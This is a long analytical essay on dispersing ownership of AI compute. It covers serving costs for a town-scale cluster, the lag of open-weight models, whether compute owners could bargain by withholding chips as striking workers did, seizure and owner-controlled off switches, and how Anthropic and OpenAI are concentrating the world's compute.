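In May 2026 SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 16 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with half processing the input and half generating the output. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output, or roughly 6,000 words and 750 words. With 512 requests running at once, the system processed 5,336 tokens a second per chip, including both input and output. Each user received about 21 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

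16 chips × 5,336 tokens per second ÷ 9,216 tokens per request ≈ 9.3 requests per second, or about 33,000 an hour

If each person sends 20 such requests a day and a tenth of the day's requests arrive in the busiest hour, the 16 chips could serve about 16,500 people.

A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the cluster is equivalent to about 40 H100s. If the world's compute at the end of 2025 were divided equally, about 16,600 people would together own that much. The close match between the two numbers is a coincidence, and different assumptions about usage would make them differ more. Still, an equal share of the world's chips would give everyone a decent assistant to use every day, even though it amounts to only 21 hours a year on one H100.

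The cluster would also be fairly cheap. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.21 per chip-hour, it would cost about $310,000 a year, or $19 a person. But that is what a large cloud company pays, and a town that rented chips could pay nearly twice as much. For a newer chip, SemiAnalysis's *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a retail price of $4.25 an hour, compared with $2.26 for an owner that buys at a large cloud company's volume.

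The town's residents would also have to share the chips, because a chip that one household kept for itself would sit almost idle. When SemiAnalysis ran a single request at a time on the same 16 chips, the user got 74 tokens a second, but each chip processed only about 33 tokens a second, less than a hundredth of its rate with 512 requests.

The town could serve considerably fewer people if they used agents, because an agent working on a piece of software for an hour can get through far more text than someone asking questions. In the newer benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* tests of coding agents, a B300 chip processes almost 72,000 tokens a second, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. That doesn't mean the town could serve 13 times as many people, because the system in those tests had already stored over 95% of the text it was reading and could reuse the earlier calculations.

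### Independence lasts only while someone publishes good models

The town in this example can do all this because DeepSeek published its model. An owner with a rack of chips but no good model has to rent the rack to a developer, which then decides what runs on it.

The best open-weight models are currently a few months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in October 2025. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Using another index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

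The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them. In August the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Half a year hardly matters to a town that wants help with letters and homework, but it could matter a great deal to owners who want to defend their computers against someone with the newest model.

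Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. A scheme meant to free people from a few American firms could therefore end up relying on a few Chinese ones, all answerable to the same government. American companies publish some open-weight models too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Google has its Gemma models, and Tunguz (2026) lists Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026 under a permissive licence.

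None of these companies has to keep releasing its models' weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 was the leading open-weight model in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models but withholds those of others, including Qwen3-Max. Some licences also restrict what users may do with the model.

Even if developers keep publishing open-weight models, those models could become less useful. Open-weight developers partly learn from closed models, sometimes by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic has said MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If closed developers got better at preventing distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind. The newest open-weight models may also become too large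 for the hardware people own. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, struggle to run Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 at all.

If publication stopped altogether, owners would keep the models they had already downloaded, and nobody could switch those off. But a four-month lag would grow to 16 months after a year if closed developers kept the same pace. For a rough comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 14 months before GPT-5.5 and scores 16 points lower on Epoch AI's index, twice the present gap. The old models could still write letters and tutor children, but customers with a choice would gradually leave, and owners would face growing pressure to lease their machines to the closed developers.

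The best reason for a dispersal scheme to hold some training capacity is that developers may stop publishing their models. That capacity need not match what frontier developers have. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research and training compute over a year, and Z.ai $216 million. A scheme might have to spend more, because costs have probably risen since those accounts, which end in 2025, and both companies could learn from stronger models. Still, the budget of New York's Empire AI suggests that a national body or a group of regions could raise sums of this size.

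A town can't afford to train models by itself, so it makes sense for small owners to hold inference hardware and for a few larger public bodies to train models that they promise to publish. Those bodies would have some power of their own, because they would choose what the models learned and when everyone else received the next version.

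## Testing whether owners could bargain by withholding compute

Towns, colleges and public trusts that owned a large share of the world's AI chips could check others' power only if they could win concessions by withholding compute, as strikers do by withholding labour. Labour scholars have studied for decades why some strikes succeed and others fail. Their findings apply fairly well to compute, though most are unfavourable to the owners.

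### What gave strikers their power

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) separates workers' associational power, which comes from organising in unions or parties, for example, from their structural power, which comes simply from their position in the economy. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers can't easily replace them, or when they can live for a while without wages. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage at one point halts far more than the work done there. *Workers' power under global capitalism* (Selwyn, 2007) explains that a few people in one workshop of a car factory can stop the whole plant and disrupt its suppliers, because each workshop's components go straight into assembly.

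Coal miners had workplace bargaining power over whole national economies. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) describes how industrial economies came to depend on coal that was mined in a few coalfields and carried along a few railways and canals to docks, factories and power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop the flow at key points along these routes. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for major industries. They often lost, but Mitchell argues that for a few decades the threat of such stoppages helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state.

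Oil gave workers much less leverage than coal had. It needed fewer of them, they worked above ground where managers could watch them, and pumps and pipelines replaced many of the railwaymen. Tankers often left port without a fixed destination, so a company facing a strike in one country could send oil from another. Mitchell describes coal as moving through a tree-shaped network with a single main channel, and oil as moving through something more like an electrical grid, with several routes to most places. American planners moved Western Europe from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

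Compute resembles oil much more than coal, because a user's request can go to any data centre that has free chips and the right software, even on another continent. Spreading ownership probably weakens the owners' bargaining position further, since each additional independent supplier gives users another way around a refusal. The miners were powerful because so much coal had to pass through so few people's hands. Giving many owners that kind of power would require a similar bottleneck, which spreading ownership probably makes less likely.

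Compute owners can bargain as strikers did only if someone powerful needs their compute and would find it hard to replace. Enough owners must also withhold it together for long enough, and the other side must not be able to take the machines.

### Who would go short

The need for compute is the easiest part to establish. *The Intelligence Curse* grew partly out of an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which predicts that physical capital, including data centres, will gain importance as human labour loses it. If that happens, governments and companies will need a great deal of compute, but not necessarily any particular owner's.

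A town that uses its chips to serve its own residents has nothing to withhold, since nobody else relies on them. That independence is worth having, but the town can pressure a developer only with machines that the developer rents from it. An owner therefore has to give up some independence to gain leverage.

Suppose owners of 20% of the world's compute refuse to rent to OpenAI but keep renting to everyone else. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when between 12 and 16 million were operating worldwide. It could rent from the other 80%, and the customers it displaced could move to the machines that had refused it. If all chips were interchangeable and free of long leases, owners of roughly 85% to 89% of the world's compute would have to join before OpenAI had less to use. Moving takes time and money, so a smaller boycott would hurt OpenAI a little, but it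 would mostly change which customers use which machines.

The owners could instead turn their machines off. The total supply of compute would then fall, and some users would have to go without, most likely those least able to afford the higher price. Epoch AI suggests that the compute leading developers don't use goes partly to smaller AI companies, people running open-weight models, and work in biology and robotics. A strike meant to restrain the largest companies might well take compute from these users, who have the fewest alternatives, before it took any from Anthropic or OpenAI.

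Owners may gain leverage over the leading developers as those developers grow. In Epoch AI's naive illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. There would then be few other tenants whose compute they could take over. On the same simple assumptions, any group of owners that still held more than 20% of the world's supply could begin to leave them short of compute by refusing to rent to either.

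### How fast the rest of the world could replace it

Car companies also tried to get around their workers by moving production. Selwyn recounts Silver's finding that they moved it from North America to Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s, and then to countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea. Each move took years, and strikes eventually broke out in the new places too. Real industrial wages in São Paulo, the centre of Brazilian car making, rose by about 10% a year between 1985 and 1989, despite rising unemployment.

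Compute would return much faster. Suppose owners withdraw a share *s* of the world's compute, and the remaining stock grows *g*-fold a year. The remainder starts at 1 − *s* of the old total and reaches the old total when (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t* = 1. Solving for *t* gives:

years until the old level returns = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, it takes about three months to replace a 20% withdrawal and about nine to replace a 50% withdrawal. The table gives replacement times in months for this rate and two slower ones.

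| Share withdrawn | Rest grows 2.5-fold a year | Rest grows 1.5-fold a year | Rest grows 1.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 6.6 | 28 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 21 | 87 |

The owners have slightly more leverage than this suggests. After three months, available compute is back to its level before the strike, but without the strike it would have been 25% higher. If the group keeps withholding a fifth of all compute as the total grows, everyone else stays about three months behind for as long as the strike lasts. A developer in a close race might pay a good deal to avoid that delay, although its rivals would be short of compute too.

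The calculation also overstates the owners' bargaining power. It assumes that owners withholding a fifth of the world's compute keep buying a fifth of the new chips and leaving them idle. If they stop buying, those chips go to someone else and the compute still in use grows faster. The recovery time is then ln(1 + *s*) ÷ ln(*g*), which is about two and a half months for a 20% withdrawal and a little over five for 50%.

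Better hardware and software can also make up for withheld chips. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers the landed aristocracy as a comparison. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but industrialists overtook them, partly because factories got much more out of an acre than farms did. The capacity to run AI agents has lately grown about 4.6-fold a year, faster than the raw compute behind it. At that rate, capacity would recover from a 20% withdrawal in less than two months and from a 50% withdrawal in five and a half months.

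Owners have the most leverage when chips or electricity are scarce. If the rest of the stock can grow only 1.1-fold a year, it would take more than two years to make up for a 20% withdrawal, which is a long time for a strike. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow within a few years, because spending on chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year and can't keep multiplying unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. A scheme that gave owners almost no leverage in a boom might therefore give them quite a lot when construction slows. But if construction slowed because demand was weak, idle machines elsewhere could replace the ones they withheld.

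### Holding out together

A compute strike would cost each person very little. If everyone had an equal share of the world's compute, withholding it for three months would cost each person about $16 in lost rent, at $3 an hour for an H100. A striking miner lost the family's whole income. Silver lists the ability to live without wages as a form of marketplace bargaining power, and people who still have jobs could easily live without their compute rent.

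The scheme is meant to protect people after their jobs have lost most of their value. If households then relied on rent from their chips for food, refusing to rent them out for long would be as hard on them as a long strike was on miners. The developers and governments on the other side would have much deeper reserves. Another source of income would help owners, but a basic income would be a poor choice in a dispute with the government that pays it.

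If the group held 20% of 16 million operating H100-equivalents, a three-month refusal would cost it about $21 billion in rent. SpaceXAI would lose up to $1.25 billion a month by withholding the machines it rents to Anthropic.

Each owner would also have a strong reason to leave the striking to others. If 1,000 trusts held that 20% in equal parts, a trust that broke ranks would bring forward the world's recovery by a little over two hours. It would collect about $21 million in rent over three months, or more if the shortage had raised prices, and would probably also benefit from any concession the others won. All the trusts would have the same incentive, and it would grow as the strike began to work.

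Workers dealt with this through unions, which is why Wright treats organisation as a source of power in its own right. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues similarly that bodies representing many people's pooled data can bargain in a way that individuals can't. A federation of compute owners could collect a small levy on rents in good times and pay it out during a refusal. It could also write a clause into every member's leases that suspends the tenant's access when the federation votes for it, so that a refusal wouldn't depend on 1,000 boards each deciding to act in the same week. A pledge that takes effect only once owners of, say, 30% of the world's compute have signed would keep early members from having to strike alone.

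Oil companies may be a closer precedent than oil workers, since compute owners are also sellers. Cheap oil from anywhere could ruin a company, so the industry spent much of the twentieth century holding supply back. Mitchell lists American government quotas and price controls, agreements not to develop new fields in the Middle East, and cartels that divided the world market. In 1943 the companies persuaded the American government to extend loans to the Saudi king to make up for oil they weren't producing. So owners of something everybody needs can restrict its supply for decades, but the oil companies had help from governments, and a scheme intended to restrain governments can't count on that. In most rich countries, competition law forbids sellers to agree to hold back supply, and lawmakers had to make an exception for unions. Compute owners would also need an exception, and they would have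 to get it early.

The federation's managers are another weak point. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that scattered owners control little because each has a small interest in any one company, while its managers know and care far more about it. A manager who hopes for a job at a frontier developer, or whose pay depends on this year's rent, has a reason to postpone a strike. A federation strong enough to stop members from defecting is also a single body that a government can threaten or take over.

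### Taking the machines

If owners withhold compute, the other side can seize it much more easily than an employer can seize strikers' labour. An employer can't get good work out of people by confiscating something. Wright points out that even in ordinary employment, a labour contract can't specify or enforce how hard someone tries, so employers either watch their workers closely or pay them more than they have to. Governments and employers have forced people to work, often with terrible violence, but skilled work done under guard tends to be poor and needs many guards.

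Even when the authorities broke a strike by force, they still needed people to do the work. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline to the Mediterranean divided. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded it with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off their food. The strikers set out on foot for Baghdad, and the police trapped them at Fallujah. According to Mitchell, the authorities imprisoned the leaders and sent the others back to K3. At Haifa in 1936, the British broke a strike by putting naval engineers on the railway and Jewish workers in the port and refinery, which was possible only because these skilled replacements were available.

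A data centre works equally well for whoever controls it. A government that took one over would need electricity, network connections, spare parts and a fairly small technical staff, and it could offer the existing staff their old jobs. It wouldn't need the owner's passwords for long, because it could wipe the machines and install its own software. It also wouldn't need the owner's models if it already had better ones. It could do all this in days.

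A government's urgent need also gives workers more bargaining power but compute owners less. Silver finds that in the early twentieth century governments extended workers' rights because they needed loyal people in the factories and at the front. During the First World War, the American and British governments put coalfields and railways under their own administrators, but they still needed miners to dig, and they excused some of them from conscription. By contrast, a government is most likely to seize compute when it urgently needs it, which is also when the owners' refusal would matter most, and it then has no reason to keep the former owners happy.

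The law gives owners some protection against seizure if the government obeys the courts. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to head off a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A ruling like that would help much less against the kind of ruler that dispersed ownership is meant to guard against, because such a ruler might ignore it.

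A government can also punish refusal without touching any hardware. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation and blocked an order that barred military contractors from dealing with the company. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation two to one.

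Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. It is somewhat encouraging that Anthropic has been able to refuse the government and stay in business, but it has billions in revenue and can afford years of litigation. A college that depends on public money for its next budget would probably give in much sooner.

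### An off switch in the owner's hands

Trammell and Ho's off switch is the most direct answer to seizure. If citizens could remotely disable the equipment they own, a government that took the building might be left with useless chips. Trammell and Ho don't give a design, but it's possible to sketch one.

An off switch that the owner has to press is weak, because soldiers can cut the network connection before anybody presses it. It would be better for each machine to stop working unless the owners renew its permission every week with a digital signature that only they can produce. Whoever seized the hardware would then need the owners' continuing cooperation, which the owners could withdraw much as workers can walk out.

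Requiring every owner's signature would make a cluster easy to stop. If it had 1,000 owners, each with a one in 1,000 chance of forgetting to sign in any given week, the machines would stop by accident in about 63% of weeks (1 − 0.999^1000). They would also stop whenever one owner refused to sign because they were angry, bribed or in need of money. If the cluster served a hospital or a power grid, that one person could endanger thousands of others, and threatening to do so would be effective blackmail.

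The machines could instead run as long as 900 of the 1,000 owners sign. It would then hardly matter if a few owners forgot, any 101 owners could still stop the cluster, and a government would have to coerce 900 people to keep it going. That seems a much better design, though it doesn't remove the danger. A fault in the app that everyone uses to sign could stop every cluster in the country at once. A thief who stole enough keys could do the same and demand a ransom. Most people would also hand their keys to a bank or an agent, and the government would then have to coerce only that bank or agent.

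An engineer who has the chips and plenty of time might defeat the lock, and the manufacturer might be able to override it. But the lock only has to hold until the government could buy replacements for the missing compute. If that would take three months, a lock that takes four months to break is nearly as useful as an unbreakable one. When chips are scarce, the lock would have to hold for much longer.

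Destroying the chips would remove any reason to seize them, but it's a poor threat. The owners can carry it out only once, they lose their property and their future bargaining power, and they can't undo a mistake. Trammell and Ho also mention companies in which minority shareholders can veto certain policy changes. A veto would let owners refuse a particular use without turning everything off, but courts would have to enforce it.

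Governments would probably resist even the better designs. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic took seriously the Defense Secretary's fear that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation. His argument would be much stronger against chips that stop unless 900 strangers keep signing. A government that didn't intend to respect its citizens' veto could ban the locks before they became widespread, though one that did could allow them despite the risk.

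### The most favourable case

The owners would have the best chance if their group were very large, compute were scarce, and their machines were spread across several countries. Suppose a federation holds 30% of the world's compute while shortages of chips and power limit the growth of everyone else's compute to 1.5-fold a year. If the federation switches its machines off, the world's available compute takes almost 11 months to return to its previous level. If the machines are divided equally among four countries and one government seizes those on its territory, the federation still withholds 22.5% of the world's compute, and the recovery takes about seven and a half months. Owners in the other three countries would also have seen that their own machines might be seized.

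Such a federation might not have to strike often. Mitchell's miners changed policy partly because people feared strikes that never took place. Wright argues that weak and middling unions cost employers money, but that a strong enough union can benefit them by helping to solve problems they can't solve individually, such as training workers whom a rival might then hire away. A strong federation might likewise persuade competing developers to accept a limit that each would adopt if the others did, because the federation could refuse compute to any developer that broke it.

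The owners would also do better to ask for something small. A developer might drop one use of its models, or open them to outside testing, to avoid falling seven months behind, but it would fight much harder over who runs the company. A ruler who expected to keep power permanently might readily accept a seven-month delay, and the owners would have little to offer or threaten afterwards.

At the end of 2025, 30% of the operating compute was up to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates Google had running. That was about 4,600 times as much as the shared system California's colleges have built, even counting every chip there as a full H100.

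## Testing whether small holdings can survive economies of scale

A federation that held 30% of the world's compute would have real bargaining power, but its members would have to survive alongside companies that order chips by the gigawatt. Those companies have lower costs for several reasons, some of which matter a great deal to model developers but hardly at all to a town that runs someone else's model.

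### Where large owners save money

A developer pays to create a model once, however many people use it. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of that went to serving customers and most went to research and development. This suggests a research bill of around $9 billion a year or more. A developer with a billion users, about as many as OpenAI has, could cover $9 billion with $9 from each user, while one with ten million users would need $900 from each.

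Smaller developers spend far less in total, but research takes a larger share of their spending. According to *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), research made up 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025 and about 42% of Anthropic's that year. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Even Konwinski, who wants a publicly supported research commons, accepts in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that it wouldn't match the largest labs' budgets. A town that runs an open-weight model avoids research costs entirely, for as long as someone keeps publishing such models.

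Networking also matters mostly for training, since an owner who just serves a model needs fast links only within a rack or two. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that even SpaceX, which has enormous sites, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

A retail customer pays nearly twice as much per hour for B300 chips as an owner who buys at a large cloud company's volume, going by SemiAnalysis figures. The biggest customers can also get investment from their suppliers. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic when Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Another advantage is early delivery. Its value is harder to estimate, but the size of advance orders gives some idea of it. Anthropic's *Higher usage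 limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another 5 from Google and Broadcom starting in 2027. A college that wants a few racks next year will be competing with those orders.

Google also designs its own chips, which Epoch AI found was the main reason it held more compute than anyone else at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents by then, about three times as many as OpenAI was using. Chip design is another cost that only the owner of a huge fleet can spread over enough chips.

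The case of electricity is more mixed. Large owners increasingly build their own power stations, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for this purpose, enough for 65% of American homes. Few small owners could build their own, but they may not need to. OpenAI's data centres use roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 16-chip cluster that could serve a town of 16,500 people would need about 44 kilowatts before cooling, which many existing buildings can supply.

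The advantage in finance is smaller than I would have guessed from the sums involved.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so nearly everyone has to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google TPUs for Anthropic's use. Most of it carries 5.75% interest, because Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. The part without that promise carries 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the promise's value, because the lenders without it are also last in line for repayment. On a five-year loan of $1 billion, the higher rate raises the annual payment by 8%, from about $236 million to $254 million. Paying retail prices for chips adds far more than that to a small owner's costs. A national government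 could also borrow more cheaply than Anthropic's backers, whose safest debt pays a percentage point more than US Treasury bonds.

Small owners lose much more than large ones by leaving machines idle. If a tenth of a town's daily requests arrive in the busiest hour, and the town buys just enough chips for that hour, the chips average 42% of their capacity over the day (10 ÷ 24). A company with customers in every time zone can fill the quiet hours or use them for research. Demand still has peaks at that scale, and Anthropic tightened some subscribers' limits at peak hours until it gained Colossus 1's capacity.

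Finally, the largest AI companies can use their revenue to buy more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company with that margin can outbid almost any other user for compute.

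### What a town pays for being small

A town's most important disadvantages are price and idle time. Retail prices are about 1.9 times what a large cloud company pays. If a large company keeps its chips busy 80% of the time and the town only 42%, the town also needs about 1.9 times as much chip time per answer. Together, these make the town's answers about 3.6 times as expensive.

A cost gap this large would ruin a cooperative that had to compete for customers on price, but it may be tolerable for a public service because the sums are small. The town's cluster costs about $19 per resident a year at a large company's prices, or about $36 at retail. A large company could provide the same service for around $10. Voters who wanted their own machines would each pay an extra $26 a year, and towns already pay for many things that a distant company could supply more cheaply.

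A small holding can therefore survive as a service if its owners subsidise it, but it is much less likely to survive as a business or as a place to train frontier models.

### Control can return without any sale

An owner who can't run the machines profitably can rent them to a frontier developer instead of selling them. The owner earns income and keeps the title, but the developer takes over most of the operational control.

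Colossus 1 shows that this can happen to very large owners. xAI built it to train its Grok models and later moved that training to Colossus 2. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that within the month it would use all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips across both sites at $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with the ones Anthropic disclosed in October, which total up to $120.5 billion. Under the October terms, the price is about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

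Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX still owns the machines but now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Elon Musk has pushed some of SpaceX's own AI projects aside.

SpaceX has kept some power over Anthropic, which rents its compute. Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the machines. Still, using that power has become more expensive. Under the terms in June, either side could give notice after three months, but the October terms rule out notice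 until January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other. By then, refusing to supply Anthropic would cost SpaceX up to $3.1 billion a month.

A small owner would face the same temptation with less to hold out for. The June terms work out at about $5.27 per chip-hour:

$1.25 billion × 12 ÷ (325,000 chips × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.27

At that price, the town's 16 chips would bring in around $740,000 a year, or $45 per resident. A town leasing only 16 chips would get less, because Anthropic was paying for a huge block that it could use almost immediately. But a broker could lease chips from hundreds of towns and offer them together, at least for work that doesn't need fast links between sites. The town could then buy its residents an AI service from a large company and keep the rest of the income. Each council's decision would be sensible, but together the councils would have given up control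 of their chips.

Something close to this already happens with buildings. Epoch AI describes five data centre projects, of 168 to 430 megawatts, that several smaller developers own through separate project companies. All five lease their space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stopped paying at one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, Google could take over the lease. Control might then pass to a hyperscaler, even though the smaller developer would still own the site.

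*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. A survey of legal title would miss nearly all of the combined amount, because a company does not hold title to what it leases.

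Smaller developers can rent compute too. Reflection AI, which is much smaller than Anthropic, is paying SpaceX $150 million a month for compute through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). That is about a twentieth of what Anthropic will pay. Renting lets new developers start without building anything, but it gives most of the machines to whoever can pay most.

### How fast two companies could absorb the rest

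The five largest developers probably still used less than half of the world's compute when Josh You of Epoch AI published his naive illustration in May 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI go from 20% to about 80% within five years. It assumes that the two companies grow a third faster than the world, for example by quadrupling each year while the world's stock triples:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

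This gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. The formula passes 100% a few months into the sixth year, so the growth gap has to close before then. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the compute the two companies would need.

Newer figures change it only slightly. Epoch AI's September estimates put the two companies at between 18% and 24% of operating compute at the end of 2025, so 20% is still a fair starting point. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, a bit slower than You assumed. If the two companies' compute grows in line with their spending, at the rates in You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it will grow about 3.4-fold in the first year, a growth factor 31% higher than the world's.

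Dylan Patel's estimates provide a separate check. He thinks about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two companies, and he forecasts 70% to 80% for 2028, according to Xu's Chinese-language summary of the interview for Wallstreetcn. The last column of the table uses 75% for 2028, keeps the share at a third for 2027, which is probably too low, and assumes the world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

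| End of year | You's illustration | With the newer growth rates | From Dylan Patel's shares of new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| 2027 | 36% | 35% | 31% |
| 2028 | 47% | 48% | 58% |

The agreement for 2026 is mildly reassuring about the method, but the later rows are much less certain. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because newer chips do more per dollar while rents have been rising. Dylan Patel counts in gigawatts, which understates the compute newer chips provide. It seems plausible that two companies will direct about half the world's compute by the end of 2028, but projections beyond that mostly show what would happen if nothing interfered.

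### What could slow or reverse it

Limits on power and suitable land could keep economies of scale from concentrating ownership. No single site has unlimited power, so even Anthropic has had to gather capacity from many places and owners. Epoch AI points out that land with a large power connection, permits and equipment is scarce, and that smaller developers already hold some of it. This scarcity spreads ownership and gives local owners in regions with spare power a better price, but the five Fluidstack sites show that it needn't spread control.

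Limits to capital spending are more serious. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. You argues that once the leading developers have taken most of the existing compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry more than doubled its spending every year. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output, so growth will probably have to slow.

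A slowdown in building wouldn't necessarily help small owners, though, because rich developers could still outbid other tenants for existing machines, as Anthropic did in Memphis. A fall in demand would hurt the developers more. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has enormous fixed commitments while its customers can leave at any time. A bust could leave lenders with racks to sell, and a public trust with cash could buy them cheaply. Refusing to rent gives owners the least leverage during a glut, but the trust would own the chips when scarcity returned.

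Small holdings probably have the best chance of surviving in the market for smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million simultaneous agents running frontier models, or billions running efficient open ones. If efficient models are good enough for most everyday work, small owners can do that work without competing at the frontier.

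The cost of a given level of service is also falling. Each unit of compute now supports about 1.8 times as many agents as it did a year earlier. An owner has to keep buying new chips to get most of this gain, and large companies get it too. But a town's need for letters, lessons and planning documents may level off, while a frontier developer can always use more compute for research. Cheaper service makes it easier for the town to stay independent, even as its shrinking share of the world's compute reduces its leverage over Anthropic.

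### Signs of which side is winning

The most useful number to watch is the two companies' share of newly installed compute. When it is higher than their share of existing compute, their overall share rises. They now take about a third of new compute and use roughly a quarter of the total, so concentration is still increasing. If their share of new compute stayed below their share of the total for about a year, You's projection would be failing.

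A dispersal scheme would need to measure separately what fraction of its own machines' chip-hours goes to work that the owners chose. A trust that kept all its chips but leased 90% of their time to one developer would lose most of its operational control, even though its list of owners stayed the same. More small owners will lease if the rent developers offer stays far above what those owners save by using their own chips.

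An early test will come in 2027, when SpaceX can first give Anthropic notice. If SpaceX takes back a large part of the machines for its own models, that will be decent evidence that an owner can regain control of compute after renting it out. If it agrees to another long period in which it can't give notice, it will have preferred the rent to the compute despite being one of the world's richest owners.

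## Pooling scattered hardware to train models over the internet

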